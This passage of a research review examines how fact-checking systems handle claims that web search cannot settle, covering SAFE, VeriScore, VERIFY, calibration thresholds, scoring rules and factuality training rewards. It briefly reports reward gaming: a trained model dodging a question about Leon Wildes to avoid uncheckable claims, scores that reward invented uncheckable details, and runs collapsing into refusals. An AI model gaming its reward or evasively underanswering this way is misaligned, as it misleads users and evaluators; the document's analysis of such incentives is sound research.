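Badshah and colleagues conclude that the gains in coverage come from the retrieved evidence. They write that HotpotQA coverage without retrieval is 7% or less, but their table shows 57%. Most of the gain on HotpotQA appeared without any evidence, so the wording of the prompt may matter a great deal. Perhaps an empty evidence slot makes the judge more likely to answer "False", which would often be right if most of the answers being judged were wrong. The paper doesn't report the verdicts, so we can't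 check this.

This test shows that a designer can set a confidence threshold for when the model receives no search results. It doesn't show how accurate the model's memory would be when a real search finds nothing, because the researchers withheld results for ordinary questions, and claims are more likely to be obscure when a real search comes back empty.

To use memory after empty searches, a designer therefore needs a separate labelled sample of claims for which search really found nothing. For a 10% error target, the Clopper-Pearson bound requires at least 29 accepted verdicts with no errors, 46 with one error or 103 with five. If the verifier were confident enough to judge only 15% of these claims, as on PopQA, getting 103 accepted verdicts would take about 690 labelled claims. In the GPT-4o news test, Google found nothing for 16% of claims. At that rate, the designer would have to search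 for about 4,300 claims to find 690 with no results. Trying several thresholds would require a statistical correction, and therefore even more claims.

The claims should also be independent. *Certified by Abstention* (2026), which sets thresholds for checking models' written reasoning, uses only one solution per problem because solutions to the same problem are related. The three Aldersby claims came from one chatbot answer, so an independent sample would include only one of them.

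Labelling the sample is even harder, because someone would have to establish whether each claim is true without the help of the search, for example by asking a parish clerk for meeting minutes. Claims that nobody can settle would drop out of the sample, and the verifier may do worst on those.

A guarantee depends on the accuracy of its labels, and automatic labels can be inaccurate. Badshah and colleagues used a small language model to compare each answer with a reference answer. When they used exact text matching instead, which rejects correct answers with different wording, Qwen3 14B's coverage of Natural Questions at a 15% target fell from 56% to zero.

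### Errors that the model holds confidently

When Qwen3 8B answered that Chad is the North African country with a plain green flag, Qwen3 14B agreed from memory and described Chad's flag as "a single solid green rectangle". Search results about Libya's former flag then led Qwen3 14B to correct its verdict. If the search had found nothing, the model would have had no reason to change it.

Setting thresholds on labelled data accounts for confident errors, because these errors raise the bound and the system then accepts fewer verdicts or none. This works only if confident errors are as common in use as they were in the labelled sample.

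In a hypothetical example, a designer sets a threshold using 500 true and 500 false claims written by people. The verifier confidently endorses 60% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones, so about 8% of its endorsements are wrong. Then a chatbot starts writing the claims, and 30% of the false ones contain errors that the verifier has also learned. If the verifier confidently endorses all of those and 5% of the other false claims, about 36% of its endorsements are wrong, although its confidence is as high as before. Badshah and colleagues therefore say that a change of writer or judge requires new thresholds. Error rates did stay below the target with their existing thresholds after a smaller change, when they repeated the web searches three months later.

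A stricter threshold may not remove confident errors either. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning. Many of Qwen3 4B's answers to TriviaQA questions, both right and wrong, had almost zero entropy, and no threshold can separate answers with the same score. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, filtering by entropy scores couldn't reduce the error rate to 15% without rejecting nearly all of the model's answers.

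Phillips and colleagues got better results by adding a classifier that predicts from the model's internal states whether its answer is correct, an approach similar to INTRA. With the classifier added, models could generally answer more questions at the same error rate. The combination was least reliable on the hardest dataset, which contained medical questions. There, semantic entropy plus the classifier didn't consistently bring error rates closer to their targets. The study tested only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

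Larger models can have the same problem when they have no evidence. Li and colleagues asked JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 to detect hallucinations in 200 general chatbot responses without reference text. The three judges matched the human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, yet their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. JEV's confidence predicted its errors with a ROC-AUC of 0.498, so a stricter threshold would have removed right and wrong verdicts at about the same rate.

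## What an "unknown" label should mean and how to count it

When a search can't settle a claim, the designer has to choose a label for it and decide how that label affects the score. The choice matters because such claims are common. In a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles, Saeed and Razniewski found that Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims on average, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% undecided. The model's accuracy is 68.4% if the undecided claims count as wrong and 97.1% if they are excluded.

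### What existing schemes do with silence

SAFE has two labels, "supported" and "not supported", so a claim for which it finds nothing gets the same label as one the evidence contradicts. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, built a checker on the same design and note that its label records whether Wikipedia supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Their copy of Wikipedia dates from December 2021, so the checker would label "Argentina won the 2022 World Cup" as "not supported".

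Two labels are enough to measure how much of a long answer a search can back up, but people misread the second one as meaning that a claim is false. Even *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes SAFE's labels as "supported or refuted".

SAFE also penalises statements that no search could settle. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example "My grandpa assembled a TV", which SAFE extracted as a claim to check. The paper's metric, VeriScore, extracts only claims about an event or state that are specific enough to verify. Three raters who compared the two systems' lists of claims preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time.

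VeriScore defines contradicted and inconclusive claims separately but scores both as "unsupported". Song and colleagues merged the two categories because contradictions were so rare. When people judged 320 claims against Google results, they found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. The merger simplifies the checker's task, but only one in 16 of the "unsupported" claims in this sample was contradicted. Most of the inconclusive claims either had a part that no search result confirmed or were too vague, such as one about "a systematic review" that didn't identify the review. The search results conflicted for only seven.

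FactBench's checker, VERIFY, separates contradicted claims from undecidable ones. It refines its search query over five rounds, then labels a claim "supported", "unsupported" or "undecidable". Here "unsupported" means that the evidence contradicts the claim, whereas in VeriScore it usually means that the evidence is incomplete or doesn't address the claim. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues added "undecidable" because a claim can be accurate but lack context, rest on outdated information or be impossible to verify with current web searches.

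That label also covers matters of opinion. Llama 3.1 405B called a Debian guidebook "a solid foundation", and VERIFY labelled this undecidable because a reviewer had praised the book but said it lacked depth. The 70B version just called the book a guidebook, which VERIFY labelled as supported. Partly because of such adjectives, the larger model had lower precision on the hardest prompts (68.6% compared with 70.1%), although the evidence contradicted a smaller share of what it wrote.

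Saeed and Razniewski have the strictest rule for evidence that doesn't address a claim. Their prompt allows "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement that is incompatible with the claim. If the claim says a school was founded in 1920 and the evidence says only that the school is in Paris, the verdict must be "insufficient". They argue that without this rule, a checker would treat missing evidence as an error in the claim and overstate the rate of false claims.

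The prompt alone didn't fully enforce the rule. Their software also searches the explanation of each "refuted" verdict for phrases such as "does not mention". This check changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts to "insufficient". A human annotator who reviewed a sample based on Wikipedia agreed with 94% of the "insufficient" verdicts and 82% of the "refuted" ones.

This is the best default of the four because it doesn't present a gap in the record as a finding. It does discard evidence when a true claim would have left traces, as with the Tokyo earthquake. A system could record the strength of that evidence as an estimate next to the label, for kinds of claims where someone has measured how often searches find nothing.

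### How the choice moves a score

In this invented example, a model makes 100 claims. A checker correctly labels 70 as supported and 10 as refuted, and labels the other 20 unknown. Half of the unknown claims are true, so 80% of all the claims are true. The last column of the table adds 20 claims that nobody can check, five of which are true.

| Way of counting | 100 claims | 120 claims |
|---|---|---|
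| Actual share true | 80% | 71% |
| Unknowns count as wrong | 70% | 58% |
| Unknowns left out | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Lower and upper bounds | 70% to 90% | 58% to 92% |
| Memory fills the unknowns | 86% | 84% |

In the memory row, the verifier is assumed to endorse 90% of the true unknowns and 70% of the false ones. In the first column it endorses nine true claims and seven false ones, bringing its total to 86. A reader who sees only "86%" can't tell that 16 of the endorsements lack evidence, or that seven of those 16 are wrong.

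The bounds come from assuming first that every unknown is false and then that every unknown is true:

lower bound = supported / all claims

upper bound = 1 − refuted / all claims.

The gap between the upper and lower bounds equals the share of unknowns. If the checker's other verdicts are right, the true figure must lie between the bounds. The other methods each give a single number, without a similar guarantee.

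A range of 20 points may be too wide to be useful, but a designer can narrow it by checking a random sample of the unknowns by hand. In a larger invented example with the same proportions, 2,000 of 10,000 claims are unknown, and people check a random 100 of those and find 50 true. The share of true claims among all the unknowns is then probably between 40% and 60%, which puts the overall figure between 78% and 82%. Any sampled claims that people can't settle would widen the range again.

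Fatahi Bayat and colleagues did something similar. Two annotators examined 570 undecidable claims and found 57% of them factual, so the researchers gave each undecidable claim half the weight of a contradicted one:

hallucination score = (contradicted + 0.5 × undecidable) / √(all checkable claims).

They use this score to choose difficult prompts for their benchmark, but they still give undecidable claims no credit when calculating the precision they publish for each model.

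The right weight for undecidable claims depends on the model. Of these claims, 68% were factual for GPT-4o and 51% for Llama 3.1 405B, so a weight of one half is about right for Llama but too low for GPT-4o.

### What each rule rewards

If a score leaves out unknowns, a model can add invented details without lowering it, as long as nobody can check them. In the table, the 20 extra claims lower the share of true claims by nine points, but the score stays at 87.5%. The model can also raise its score by replacing a claim that could be found wrong, such as "the repairs cost £38,000", with an uncheckable one that almost certainly won't be, such as "residents welcomed the repairs".

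Counting unknown claims as wrong removes that incentive, but a chatbot trained this way would learn to omit true claims about obscure subjects like Aldersby. The model in the example could raise its score from 70% to 87.5% by deleting all 20 unknown claims, although ten of them are true.

When the verifier uses its own memory to label the unknown claims, those it judges plausible raise the score. The 20 extra claims lower that score by less than two points. If a developer then trains a model on the score, the training rewards any error that the verifier labels as true, such as the misprinted repair bill, and the model learns to repeat it.

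Giving each unknown claim partial credit v doesn't fully solve the problem. If supported claims earn 1 and refuted claims earn 0, adding an unknown claim raises the average whenever v is higher than the current average. The fairest v is the share of unknown claims that are true, but that share falls if the model learns to invent more details, so evaluators have to keep measuring it.

### Unknowns in factuality training

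Recent work on training models to be factual uses several of these rules. *FACTALIGN* counts a sentence as a good example only if the checker finds support for every claim in it, so one true but undocumented detail disqualifies the sentence.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, base their reward on VeriScore. If F is the number of supported claims and T is the total, the reward is

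F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0),

where λ and μ set the weight of the last two terms. In the invented example, the first term is 70/101, or 0.69. Deleting the 20 unknowns raises it to 70/81, or 0.86, and leaves the second term unchanged. Only the third term could discourage the deletion, if the shorter answer seemed less helpful.

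The researchers added the third term after seeing a model exploit an earlier reward. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model called him an immigration attorney, wrote that details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. It avoided uncheckable claims about Wildes without really answering the question.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, treat missing evidence the opposite way. An answer earns 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise, so unknown claims don't lower the score. The method also penalises the model being trained for drifting far from its original behaviour, which should limit how much it learns to avoid contradictions by making uncheckable claims.

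The share of unsupported claims in Qwen3 8B's long answers fell from 76.2% to 45.8%, compared with 51.7% when the researchers used VeriScore as the reward. This test counted unknowns as wrong, so the model can't have improved just by replacing false claims with uncheckable ones. But the researchers discarded training questions for which they retrieved fewer than three documents, because sparse evidence is often not enough for a reliable check, so the training left out the subjects on which unknowns are most common.

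*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes search from the training loop and bases the reward on a prepared checklist of facts and a reward model that estimates truthfulness. The method relies on verified knowledge that the original model has expressed, which should screen out some shared errors. But for a claim outside the checklist, if the reward model has learned the same mistake as the model being trained, there is no retrieved document to correct it.

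Some evaluations also still count unknowns as wrong. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the checker and divides the number of supported claims by the number of extracted claims.

### How reliable the scores are

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five training methods, including *FACTALIGN* and the reward by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, but couldn't reproduce any of them in full. None of the five substantially improved the factuality of Llama 3.1 8B. Some runs were much smaller than the originals, and the one based on Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward had a tenth of the published training, so this isn't strong evidence that the original gains weren't real.

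Their audit of VeriScore is more informative about unknowns. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward based on VeriScore would therefore penalise many claims that people consider supported. The audit counted a rejection as correct whenever the evidence didn't settle the claim, so probably more than 35% of the rejected claims are true.

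The label also depends heavily on which sources the checker searches. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for models that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. Passages from the Wikipedia articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search results had supported. An "unknown" label therefore means little unless the record also names the sources searched.

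A model's own abstentions cause a similar counting problem. One of the five methods, FAITH, produced answers so short that many contained no claims. On one set of prompts, its precision was 10% if those answers scored zero and 78% if they were left out. Another method, KnowRL, gives +2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. If q is the chance of being right, answering earns 3q − 1 on average, so this part of the reward favours answering only when q is above two thirds. Some training runs with this method collapsed into refusals. Amatya and colleagues recommend publishing the number of claims and the abstention rate with every score, which would make these cases easy to spot.

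### A record for each claim

A single "unknown" label hides what a user needs to know next. A workable record would have these fields:

- **Verdict:** true, false or unknown.
- **Basis:** evidence or memory, for any verdict of true or false.
- **Reason:** why the evidence didn't settle the claim, kept even if memory then supplied a verdict.
- **Search:** the sources, queries and date.
- **Next step:** retry, second source, human review or none.

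Five reasons cover most cases.

| Reason | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing found | All searches finished, but none returned a page about the repair bill | Reword the query, then try the council's accounts |
| Insufficient | A news story confirms the repairs but gives no price | Search a second source for the price |
| Conflicting | One page gives £38,000 and another £31,000 | Ask a person to trace both figures |
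| Tool failure | The search timed out | Retry before giving a verdict |
| Not checkable | "The repaired footbridge is charming" | None; leave it out of the score |

The software should fill in as much of the record as it can, because a model may describe a search that never happened. The verifier has to judge whether passages are insufficient or conflicting, so a designer should test those labels against labels assigned by people.

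"Evidence" in the basis field should mean that the record includes a passage that supports or refutes the claim. The model may not have relied on that passage, but a reader can at least check it, whereas a verdict from memory comes with no passage to check.

With these records, the designer can publish the counts behind a score. For the invented example, these would be "70 supported, 10 refuted, 20 unknown", with the unknowns split by reason. If the system also consults the model's memory, the designer can add that the model leaned towards supporting 16 of the 20 from memory. Tool failures should stay in the final count only if retries also fail, since they reflect the state of the search tool and not the claims. The "not checkable" group needs occasional auditing, because a checker could make its coverage look better by moving difficult claims into it.

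### Unknowns that a second source settles

An "unknown" label is often provisional. *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first looks up a claim in the DBpedia database. If the verifier answers "not enough info", the system rewrites the claim as several web queries and tries again. For example, DBpedia didn't settle the claim that Eric Trump's father is banned from ever becoming president, but a news snippet calling Donald Trump the president-elect did.

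Using web search as a backup to the database helped on claims that had a definite answer. With GPT-4o mini as the verifier, it raised the F1 score on 1,000 FEVER claims from 0.83 to 0.92. In one set-up, the web search ran for only about 23% of the test claims.

Kolli and colleagues also took 150 claims that FEVER's annotators had labelled "not enough information" but for which their own system had found evidence. They asked two people whether that evidence was sufficient. At least one accepted it for more than 70% of the claims, and the published agreement figures imply that both did for a little under half.

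We can't conclude from this that 70% of unknowns can be settled, because the sample included only claims for which the system had already found something, and the two people often disagreed (kappa 0.385). The web-stage prompt also forbade "not enough info", so the verifier had to answer "supported" or "refuted" however weak the snippets were. The researchers acknowledge that their system has no proper way to report missing evidence. Their results support searching again after an unknown, but the second stage needs an "unknown" option too.

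Saeed and Razniewski note that a claim they couldn't verify in early 2026 may become verifiable or refutable later, as Wikipedia and other sources change. A system that stores the date and sources of each search can recheck claims it labeled unknown when a new source appears.

### Whether too many unknowns make a checker useless

A checker that answers "unknown" to a third of all claims may not seem worth using, and having people review every unknown claim is rarely practical. If a service checks 10,000 claims a day, labels 20% of them unknown, and each review takes ten minutes, reviewers would need to work a total of about 333 hours a day.

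*FactBench* provides some evidence for letting a verifier use its own knowledge when search finds nothing. Factcheck-GPT, which does this, generally matched human labels more often than VERIFY did. The annotators marked a claim "factual" only if they found support on the web, so the model's memory may have helped where the automatic search missed that support. But the two systems used different language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory. The researchers had also filtered out very specific requests, leaving prompts on popular topics. VERIFY's results correlated better with the human labels across whole answers, especially for claims that people couldn't confirm.

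Designers can reduce the number of "unknown" labels without hiding any by retrying searches, checking a second source, and using prompts or training that discourage needless abstentions. A verdict from the model's memory is defensible if someone has measured how often such verdicts are wrong for that kind of claim when search finds nothing, and if the record shows that the verdict came from memory.

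The verifier's memory can also help decide which claims people review first. In the invented example, the verifier rejects four of the 20 unknowns from memory, and three of those four are false. Four unknowns chosen at random would include two false ones on average, so reviewers who start with the rejected claims find errors faster. But the verifier endorsed seven of the ten false claims, so endorsed claims should stay in the review queue if a mistake would be serious.

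For the remaining claims, a checker that doesn't answer "unknown" has to guess. If the Aldersby answer is for a casual reader, the checker can confirm the flood and the reopening and state that it found no source for the £38,000. An auditor who needs the figure would have reason, from the same record, to ask the parish clerk.
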